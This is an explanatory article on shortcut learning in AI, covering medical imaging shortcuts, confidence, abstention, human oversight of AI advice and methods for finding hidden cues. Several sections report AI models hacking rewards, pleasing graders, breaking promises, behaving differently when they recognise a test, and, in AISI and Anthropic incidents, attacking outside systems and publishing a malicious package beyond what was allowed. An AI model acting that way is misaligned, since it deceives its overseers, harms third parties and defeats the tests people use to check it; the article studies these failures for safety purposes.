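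Shen and colleagues suggest that training on people's ratings of its answers taught GPT-5 to be agreeable. If so, agreeing with the user would be a learned shortcut, since it often earns a good rating but fails when the user is wrong. The results fit this explanation, but they do not isolate the effect of that training.

### Reward hacking

Developers train many newer models partly with rewards, especially agents, which carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor. The model attempts a task, a grader (often a program) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score takes the place of the labels used in other kinds of training. A shortcut in reward-based training is called reward hacking, which means earning the reward, or passing the check, without doing the task it was meant to measure.

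Suppose a grader runs ten tests on a program the model has written. The model can pass by solving the problem, or by writing a program that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Both get full marks, just as shape and position both fitted the pictures of stars and moons. If honest attempts pass 60% of the time and the trick works 95% of the time, training will reinforce a try at the trick more often than an honest attempt. The trick's advantage shrinks as the model gets better at the task, but it returns when developers set harder tasks.

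The hospital mark was already in the X-ray, whereas an agent can search for a way to cheat. It may look for a hidden answer key or try to read the grading program. The US standards agency NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test task with information it was not meant to have.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published rates of reward hacking across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

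Even the lowest of these rates could matter. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's view that developers should aim for a rate very close to 0%, because agents have many opportunities to cheat in a day's work. If an agent had 100 independent opportunities and a 0.8% probability of cheating on each, it would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once. At 4.1% per opportunity, that probability would be 98%.

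### Learning to please the grader

A model might learn a separate trick for each kind of task, or it might learn one general rule of working out what the grader will reward and doing that. The general rule is hard to detect because it produces the intended behaviour whenever the grader rewards that behaviour. More varied training tasks may not remove it, because a model that predicts the grader correctly gets full reward on every task. The hospital mark, by contrast, had exceptions, such as ill patients at the healthier hospital.

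Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two rules. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If R is the share of answers in the first style, the measure is

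R(grader wants it, users don't) − R(users want it, grader doesn't).

A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers set the two parties against each other because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing. For their main results, they converted the rates to log-odds so that rates near 0% or 100% could be compared fairly with the rest. When they checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified the right one, though it was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

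They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader grew during training, whether the alternative was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two of these other parties.

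In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
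|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it learned from any documents, so the documents did not make it much more dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

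This is good evidence that training by reward can strengthen a general tendency to please the grader. The size of the effect is less certain. The increase was small or unclear on two of the four main coding tests. Later versions might simply have absorbed the documents better, although Højmark and colleagues examined that explanation and found it insufficient. The released o3 also had safety training, which these versions lacked.

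### What greater capability has changed

More capable models get more questions right, and some of that improvement remains under stress tests. Gemini 3 Pro had a lower mirage score than Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three benchmarks in the table above, because it scored higher with images and lower without them. On the 40 questions with substituted images, GPT-5 was right 52% of the time, compared with 42% for the older GPT-4o. The newest models in these image tests are from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them.

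Other shortcuts have not declined with capability. Asadi and colleagues found that, in some cases, newer versions of a model described missing images more often than older ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, which require a model to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend as capability increased. AISI concludes that the details of training strongly influence cheating. Gray Swan's results also suggest that training matters, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places.

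The low rates also depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time in Gray Swan's scenarios but 11% in CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That was still the lowest rate on CheatBench, and the next lowest was 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% may also be too low. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that this model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that recognises a test may cheat less during it than in ordinary work.

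More capable models can also do more harm when they take shortcuts. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI says it could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure.

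## Why does a deployed system not notice that its shortcut has stopped working?

Most models learn from their errors only in training. After deployment, the weights usually stay fixed and the inputs arrive without labels, so a wrong answer doesn't change the model. In the two-hospital example, the model that relies on the mark does the same calculation whether or not the mark is still correlated with pneumonia.

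A person has more ways than a deployed system to notice that a rule of thumb has failed. Suppose a radiologist has learned that X-rays from portable machines usually show sicker patients, and then moves to a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. She knows that the machine does not cause pneumonia, and she can read the patient's notes or look at an older X-ray. If an unusual number of patients seem ill, she may start to doubt her rule, and she can ask a colleague or wait for a blood test before she decides. AI systems have some of these resources, and which ones they have depends on the type of system.

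| Resource | Fixed classifier | Language model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of which cues matter | Only what its training data and design favour | Broad knowledge from text, which it may not apply | The same as a language model |
| Other sources of information | None beyond its input | The prompt, and documents if it has a search tool | Tools for searching and running tests |
| Doubt | A confidence score | A confidence score or a statement of uncertainty | The same, plus the means to check |
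| Asking or waiting | Only if designers add abstention | It can ask or decline | It can ask or stop, if its instructions and tools allow |

### Prior knowledge has benefits and costs

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, compared how people and image networks choose between cues. They drew unfamiliar objects in five categories. Each object consisted of coloured patches arranged in five straight segments. Both the arrangement of the segments (the object's shape) and a second cue indicated the object's category. The second cue differed between experiments: a patch of a certain colour in a certain place, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole object.

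In each experiment, 25 people saw 300 training pictures for one second each, guessed the category and then learned whether they were right. After every 60 pictures, they took a test that mixed four kinds of trial and gave no feedback. "Both" trials kept the shape and the rival cue together as in training, while "conflict" trials combined the shape of one category with the rival cue of another. "Shape" trials included only the shape, and "non-shape" trials included only the rival cue. The researchers counted an answer in a conflict trial as right if it followed the shape, so each way of solving the task produces a different pattern of scores.

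| Cue the learner uses | Both | Conflict | Shape | Non-shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | High | High | High | Low |
| Rival cue | High | Low | Low | High |
| Shape and rival cue | High | Medium | High | High |
| Neither | Low | Low | Low | Low |

When shape and a rival cue each always predicted the category, people relied on shape in three of the four experiments. In those three, they scored between 20% and 24% when given only the rival cue, compared with 20% for guessing. The network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary photographs, favoured the rival cue.

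The researchers then removed the shape from 20% of the training pictures, which made the rival cue the better predictor. The network now relied almost exclusively on the rival cue. In the same three experiments, people kept relying on shape and still performed at chance when given only the rival cue. A network trained beforehand to prefer shape still switched to the more predictive cue, even when the researchers froze all but the last of its 50 layers.

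The colour of the whole object was the exception. When the two cues were equally reliable, 12 people relied on shape and 13 on colour. When shape became less reliable, only 7 of 25 relied on shape.

People's preference for shape would have protected them if the rival cue had later stopped working, but not if the shape had changed instead. A statistical model without preconceptions learned both cues. The study shows only which cue people choose, not whether they notice when it fails, because the tests gave no feedback.

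Two follow-up experiments measured how much human preferences hinder learning. In the first, the objects had no consistent shape, so only the rival cue could identify the category. People scored 99% when the cue was the colour of the whole object and 52% when it was the size of the patches. They scored 21% with the colour of one segment and 17% with a single patch, so they had learned nothing from either. The network learned all four cues.

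In the second, the researchers told people which cue to use, showed them examples, gave them three seconds per picture and offered a larger bonus. People still could not learn the segment or patch cue. In a pilot study, people could point accurately to where a patch had been, so poor eyesight does not explain the failure. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the task overloads working memory. Human limits may therefore prevent people from learning some shortcuts, but they also prevent people from learning some rules that work.

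### Why confidence can stay high

A classifier's confidence score is the probability it assigns to its chosen label. The score depends on how strongly the input's cues favour that label over the others, and they can favour it strongly even when the input doesn't resemble anything in the training data.

At a margin of 5, the two-weight model from the section on training gives the right label a probability of 99.3%. If the shortcut cue reverses, the margin becomes −4, and the model gives the wrong label a probability of 98.2%. Every answer is then wrong, but confidence has fallen by only about one percentage point. If the cue instead became twice as strong as in training, confidence would rise to 99.99%, even though the model had never seen such an input.

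Many classifiers also have no output for "none of these". Their probabilities must add up to 100%, so a model whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" has to split that total between them even when the picture shows a bus.

Even an accurate confidence score can become misleading when the population changes. In the two-hospital example, a model that reads only the mark could give a 40% probability of pneumonia for every X-ray from hospital A and 4% for every one from B. Those figures are correct in training. If 22% of patients at each hospital later have pneumonia, the model will still give 40% and 4%. A check for unfamiliar images would not raise an alarm either, because the images look the same as before.

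Language models can express uncertainty, but they don't always do so when they should. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases. A confident right answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The best models came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone. Several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often, especially open models and those with special medical training. Some of the tested models, including Fable 5, have since been replaced by newer versions.

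### Learning to decline

Abstention means a system declines to answer and passes the case on. The simplest method is to decline whenever confidence is below a set threshold. A higher threshold prevents more errors but also turns away more cases that the system would have got right. In the two-weight model, a 95% threshold would let every wrong answer through after the reversal. A 99% threshold would stop them all, but nobody would know to choose it without having seen the failures.

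A model can also learn to decline, although ordinary training gives it no reason to. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, studied models that answer questions about images and often do so even when the image is missing. They compared the lowest average loss a model can reach with the lowest it can reach while ignoring the image. The difference is

I(A; V | Q),

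the information that the image V carries about the answer A once the question Q is known. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" half the time and the image settles it, ignoring the image adds 0.69 to the average loss. If the answer is "yes" 95% of the time, it adds only 0.20. When the wording of the question nearly gives the answer away, training therefore hardly distinguishes a model that looks at the image from one that doesn't.

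The second part of their explanation is that ordinary training data contain no blank or mismatched images. So the loss does not depend on how a model responds to one, and no example rewards it for declining to answer. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had seen the most likely image for the question.

To fix this, they first train the part of the model that passes image information to the language model, so that it matches each question with its own image rather than with others. They then show the model each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image of a different kind. They train it to give the usual answer for the right image and to refuse to answer for the other three.

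The researchers tried this on ten open models, training some with several random seeds, for a total of 15 runs. Before training, the models answered 45% to 88% of questions paired with blank or wrong images as if the image supported the question. After training, they did so for 3% to 18%. These figures are probably too high, because the AI judge that scored the answers flagged more of them than human annotators did. The averages over four runs of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, show where the method worked and what its drawbacks were.

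| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a question about a blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Answers from a wrong image of a different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Answers from a wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Declines although the image is right | 2.6% | 14.8% |

These four runs differed only in their random seed, but the share of valid images they refused ranged from 3.5% to 25%. Two runs of another model, InternVL3-8B, differed even more, refusing 6% and 44% of valid images. After training, developers can adjust the balance between refusing valid images and giving unsupported answers by changing the score of the word that starts a refusal. In a separate test on one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this reduced refusals of valid images from 29% to 10% but raised unsupported answers from 6% to 10%.

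Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often bad inputs occur. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 uploads are blank or wrong, split equally among the three kinds. At the average rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training would prevent between three and four unsupported answers and cause about 120 extra refusals of valid images. A hospital might accept this if a radiologist could quickly take over the refused cases, but not if each refusal delayed treatment.

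A separate program can also filter a model's answers. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) built one that measures how well parts of the image match the question. They tested it with 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Used alone, it let through about 10% of blank or unrelated images. The researchers point out that a model's confidence in its answer is not evidence that the image supports the question. Such a filter can only discard answers, though. In Ahmed and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two strong filters stopped unsupported answers about as well as training did, but left fewer correct answers on valid images (38% and 40%, versus 45%).

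None of this would catch the mark-reading model. An X-ray from hospital B is a real chest X-ray that shows whether the patient has pneumonia, so a system trained to decline unsuitable images should accept it. Ahmed and colleagues' tests suggest that models learn to decline only the kinds of bad input they see in training. When the researchers added refusals of unanswerable questions to the training data, but no wrong or blank images, one model still answered 77% of the bad inputs. To teach a model to decline when a shortcut fails, developers would need examples of that failure.

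### Missing context in medicine

The model's input may also lack the information that would correct an error. In *One Patient, Many Contexts*, Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) call the result a contextual error, an answer that looks appropriate given the medical record but is wrong because the model lacks or misunderstands the context. Nature Medicine published the final version in 2026 as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*. The paper is a perspective that argues for a research direction and does not report an experiment.

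It gives two common causes: distribution shift between hospitals, regions or populations, and training on general medical literature, exam questions and narrow tasks, which leave out much of the complexity of real care. Only some of these errors come from shortcuts. For example, a model that recommends a standard dose because its input omitted the patient's kidney disease may be applying the intended rule with too little information.

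Li and colleagues argue that the usual remedies do not scale well. Fine-tuning needs labelled data for each new setting, and prompting depends on the prompt writer's skill and time. Looking up documents works only if somebody has collected suitable ones, which is difficult for patients from under-represented groups. They propose "context switching", in which a model adjusts its reasoning to the situation without retraining. For example, a model might classify a tumour from tissue images when it has them, and use laboratory values and clinical notes when it doesn't. This would give a model some of the radiologist's flexibility, but it would first have to detect that its usual source was missing or unreliable.

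The evidence that current models can notice when a shortcut has stopped working is mixed at best. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (2026) describes studies in which performance fell when models had to ask follow-up questions, deal with incomplete information or revise a decision as new details emerged. In another experiment, researchers changed multiple-choice medical questions so that the right answer became "none of the other answers". Accuracy fell sharply, by more than a third in some leading systems, although the questions required the same medical reasoning. The models may have been picking out familiar answers, but rejecting every option may also be harder than choosing one. Both findings were published in 2025, and newer models may do better.

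### When an agent misreads the evidence

Agents can collect further evidence, but that helps only if the evidence changes what they do. In September 2026, Anthropic analysed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had to find a secret string on a practice target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

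In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model generally described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

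Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the outputs that the original had received, one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the original model's reasoning clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. It attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72% of steps and did not address the question in the other 27%. The comparison may overstate the bias, because the copies had not seen the instruction about internet access, which gave the original model a reason to expect a simulation. But the original model never systematically tested that expectation after it got online.

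The researchers edited the record and reran the model from intermediate points to learn what would have changed its behavior. When they added stronger signs of a real network just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, it said the network might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of those reruns, roughly as often as before. A line stating outright that the server was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

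Giving an agent a way to stop can also help. In another of the incidents, an internal research model lost its practice target when the machine shut down, then attacked unrelated systems nearby. The researchers reran it with a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up in every rerun that started when it found the target gone, but in 40% of those that started later, when it was reasoning about whether the internet was real.

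Nobody has shown that a learned shortcut caused these models' failure to revise a conclusion. Anthropic found no single cause in training, and this biased reasoning did not become more common during the reinforcement learning runs it examined. The effect of the earlier reminders suggests that the model's own preceding activity contributed. In simulated versions of the PyPI incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

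### Does a human supervisor supply the correction?

Many plans for safe use assume that a person will notice when a model is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 American clinicians. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes. They assessed two patients without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one.

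The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes biased models that imitated learned shortcuts. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

| Help from AI | Change from the 73.0% baseline, without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
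|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from biased predictions. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so a modest effect is still possible. The study does show that a visible sign of a shortcut is not enough to make clinicians reliably reject predictions based on it. However, the cases were written descriptions, and half of the AI predictions came from biased models, which is probably a larger share than clinicians would see in practice.

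Training people to use AI does not solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult GPT-4o on six fictitious cases, and about 70% did. Physicians whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those with an error-free version.

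A follow-up trial was more encouraging. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light gave the physicians a second source of information, but the trial cannot separate its effect from that of the accuracy figure. The traffic light would also be less useful if all the models shared a shortcut, since the three raters might then rate a wrong answer highly.

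Experienced people are somewhat better at catching an AI system's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The 30% error rate in the last 40 suggestions was high, and no real AI system was involved, so these results can't be used to predict what would happen in a clinic.

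Supervisors may also defer to the AI after noticing a problem. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, trainee doctors changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of the cases where they had classified the image correctly and the AI's estimate was wrong. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. It contrasts this with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice and more on their own judgement. The dermatologists' expertise or the task may explain the difference.

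Having a person present is therefore not enough of a safeguard. *From model failure to system harm* cites work on what effective oversight needs, including the knowledge to judge an answer, enough time and attention, and the authority to overrule the system. It is hard to give people that knowledge when they cannot see the cue, as was the case with the information about race in X-rays.

### People take shortcuts too

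The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study could follow the simple rule of accepting the suggestion. The rule worked ten times in a row and then began to fail. Many of the radiologists kept following it, although they had the mammogram in front of them and knew how to read it. Participants in Malhotra and colleagues' study also tended to settle on one cue and keep it. The researchers never saw people switch from one cue to the other during training, and they suggest that people stay with a cue as long as it earns enough reward.

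People may therefore still fail to notice a failing shortcut, despite their other resources. But different people may at least rely on different cues. In the experiment with the colour of the whole object, the group split almost evenly between shape and colour, so its members would have disagreed once the two cues indicated different answers. Such disagreement can prompt someone to investigate. Identical copies of a deployed model rely on the same cues and tend to make the same mistake everywhere, so they don't provide that warning. Clinicians who all receive the same AI suggestion could also lose some of this warning, if they follow the suggestion as often as the mammogram readers did.

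## How can testers find shortcuts that nobody suspected?

DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between X-rays because they already suspected that their models used them. Testers can only run this kind of test on cues they have thought of. To find unknown cues, they need tests more like Pfungst's experiment with blinders, which showed that Hans had to see the questioner but did not yet show what he was responding to.

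Testers of AI systems have several ways to narrow a search like this, and each has different requirements and weaknesses.

| Method | What testers need | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing the data | Recorded facts about each example, such as the clinic or camera | Cues that nobody recorded |
| Removing the evidence | Knowledge of where the intended cues are | Shortcut cues in the same place |
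| Grouping the errors | Labelled examples that the model gets wrong | Cues that cause no errors in the available data |
| Proposing cues and editing them out | A way to describe a cue and remove it cleanly | Cues such as topic or style |
| Heat maps | Access to the model | Cues without a clear location |

### Auditing the data

Testers can start auditing the data before anyone has trained a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called G-AUDIT, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed, to images, clinical notes and tables of patient data. The method gives each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the width of the image, separate scores for utility and detectability.

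Utility is the amount that an attribute A reveals about the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the two-hospital example, 22% of all patients are ill, which gives an entropy of 0.76 bits. Once the hospital is known, the average entropy is 0.61 bits, so the hospital's utility is 0.15 bits, or about a fifth of the original uncertainty. If both hospitals had the same rate of illness, it would be zero. G-AUDIT also rescales these figures and corrects them for chance.

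An attribute with high utility is a risk only if a model can detect it in the input. G-AUDIT therefore trains a separate network to predict the attribute from the input, and measures how much its predictions reveal about the true value. This can overstate detectability if the network recognises the disease and guesses the attribute from that. In *Data AUDIT* (2023), Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues showed this by inventing an attribute that was correlated with the diagnosis but changed nothing in the images. Networks still predicted it better than chance. When the researchers measured detectability among patients with the same diagnosis, the effect disappeared. The corrected measure could still pick up real but nearly imperceptible changes to an image.

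G-AUDIT gave the following scores for a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, where the task was to tell malignant from benign lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
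| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes have no medical meaning, but they can indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions, so the original height and width must have left other traces in the images. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but carried almost no information about the label in this collection.

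The earlier study examined another collection of skin images, from two sources. Previous research had already found that models could use rulers in such images as a cue for melanoma. Pavlak and colleagues ranked the source of the image as a greater concern than rulers or ink markings, and believed they were the first to report this risk.

To estimate how much harm an attribute could do, Drenkow and colleagues planted an easily detected artificial cue, varied its utility, and trained models at each level. They then reversed the cue in the test data. When the cue's utility matched that of the highest-ranked skin-image attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly a worst case, because real attributes are harder to detect and may not reverse completely.

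The audit cannot show whether a particular model uses an attribute. Someone with medical knowledge also has to decide whether using it would be wrong, since some attributes, such as age in skin cancer, are relevant to the risk of disease. Each score covers only one attribute, so the audit could miss two attributes that predict the label only in combination.

### Removing the evidence

Testers can look for unrecorded cues by removing the part of the input that should contain the answer. If a model still performs well, it must be using something else. The tests that removed the images from medical questions applied this method to language models.

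In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained separate networks to recognise five conditions from the full images, from images with the lungs blacked out, and from images showing only the lungs. Both kinds of masked image came in two versions, one masked along the outline of the lungs and the other along a rectangle around them.

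Networks given only the image outside the rectangle still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia and 0.85 for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60 and 0.72. The networks must therefore have used information in the rest of the image beyond those three attributes.

Some of that information could be legitimate. An enlarged heart, one of the five conditions, remains visible when only the lungs are missing, and fluid can extend beyond the lungs' outline. To check this, the researchers showed a radiology resident images with the lungs removed. The images contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. This suggests that the networks were using cues that doctors do not, although the test involved only one resident, who had no other information about the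 patients.

Networks trained on full images also did better on images with the lungs missing than on images showing only the lungs. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut, since both kinds of image were unfamiliar to them and the lungs-only images kept less of the original picture. On X-rays from another collection, the networks trained on images without lungs had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63, so most of what they had learned did not carry over.

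A second experiment shows how this method can miss a shortcut. The researchers trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. Doctors check for glaucoma by comparing the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with that of the cup, a hollow at the disc's centre. Networks trained on images with the disc masked had AUCs of 0.58 and 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask, compared with 0.78 for networks that saw only the disc. By this test, the networks appeared to be using the right part of the image.

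But the networks seemed to respond to the size of the disc, which alone is not a sign of glaucoma. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0. The test shows that a model can rely on the wrong property of the right part of an image. It does not prove that networks trained on full images rely on disc size, because the enlarged area also included some surrounding tissue.

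### Grouping the errors

If a model's mistakes have something in common, they may point to a shortcut. Slice discovery methods search for groups of similar mistakes automatically. They usually convert each input into a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together, then look for clusters with many errors. In the two-hospital example, such a method could discover that every false alarm came from hospital A and every missed patient from hospital B, even if nobody had recorded the hospital.

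Someone then has to work out what the members of a group have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 people to do this for a model that recognises objects in photographs. The participants saw groups produced by two slice discovery methods, or randomly chosen mistakes, and described the kind of picture they thought the model did badly on. The researchers checked 180 of these descriptions by running the model on other pictures that matched them.

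People's descriptions were more likely to be correct when they saw the automatic groups than when they saw random mistakes. But different people often described the same group differently, and descriptions that fitted more of the pictures in a group were not significantly more likely to be correct. For example, a group might contain 20 missed stop signs, all in snow, when the model recognises most snowy stop signs and misses only those that snow partly covers. The description "snow" would fit every picture in the group without identifying the cause of the errors.

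Many newer methods use a separate language model to write the descriptions. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) warn that these descriptions may be wrong because the language model has no access to how the tested model reached its answers. Their alternative works only on models that first predict a list of concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predict the label from that list. Testers can change one concept at a time and measure its effect on the answer. This ties the explanation to the model's calculation, but the method cannot name a cue missing from the list.

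A model may also rely on several shortcuts in different parts of the image. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) looked for them by comparing three networks. For bird photographs, for example, these are the network under test, a network that predicts the background, and a reference network that predicts the type of bird and was trained on data with a roughly balanced mix of backgrounds.

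The researchers divide each picture into a grid and rank the squares by how much they influence each network. They remove the part of the ranking that the reference network's ranking accounts for, then check whether the tested network's ranking still matches the background network's. If it does, the tested network may be using the background. They then group the pictures by the squares responsible for the match.

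Across five image collections, these groups had different error rates, and inspecting the riskiest groups first uncovered a large share of the errors. An average over a whole collection could have hidden these differences. The method can reveal unexpected ways in which a model uses an attribute, such as the background, but testers must suspect that attribute before they can train the other two networks.

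All these methods depend on the available test data, as *FailureAtlas* (2025) points out. A cow detector that relies on grass makes no mistakes if every cow in the test stands on grass, so there are no errors to group.

### Proposing cues and editing them out

Testers can check many possible cues more easily in text, because a program can search for a phrase and rewrite the sentence without it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the whole process for programs that classify text.

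In UNMASK, a language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and suggests patterns that should not matter for the task. It writes each one as a rule that a computer can check, such as whether a sentence contains "never". UNMASK tests whether each pattern is associated with a label, and repeats the test on a separate part of the data to remove chance findings.

So far this is only an audit of the data. To find out whether a trained classifier uses a pattern, UNMASK first looks at examples that contain it but have a different label from the one it usually accompanies. If the classifier tends to give the usual label anyway, a language model rewrites some examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. A second language model checks the meaning. The measure is

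Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text),

where p is the classifier's probability for the label that usually accompanies the pattern. If Δp is clearly negative on average, the edit has removed something that the classifier was using.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on BERT and on RoBERTa, a later model with a similar design, after training both to judge whether one sentence follows from another. UNMASK selected ten patterns, including negation and words shared by the two sentences, and confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. One pattern paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high when it appeared, but neither model relied on it, so a strong correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses the cue.

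UNMASK also found patterns associated with positive or negative reviews, but none of the 13 it could test affected the classifiers. The researchers expected this, because words such as "wonderful" express the sentiment the classifiers are supposed to detect. The result is limited evidence that the method can reject false leads, since an edit that preserves the sentiment may replace one positive word with another.

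Most of the patterns UNMASK confirmed in the inference task were already well known. The language model that suggested them may have been trained on text describing them, so rediscovering them is only modest evidence that UNMASK can find something new. In a less familiar dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, UNMASK also found associations with length, formatting and apologetic refusals, but the researchers did not test whether any model had learned to use these.

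The edits can be imperfect. The correct label stayed the same in 94 of the 100 checked. An edit may also change other properties of the text, and UNMASK often removes several patterns at once, so Δp can exaggerate the effect of each one. UNMASK also cannot find cues such as topic or writing style if no simple rule can express them.

### What heat maps add

Heat maps seem to offer a more direct way to find an unknown cue. Some heat-map methods calculate how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others cover parts of the image and measure how the score changes.

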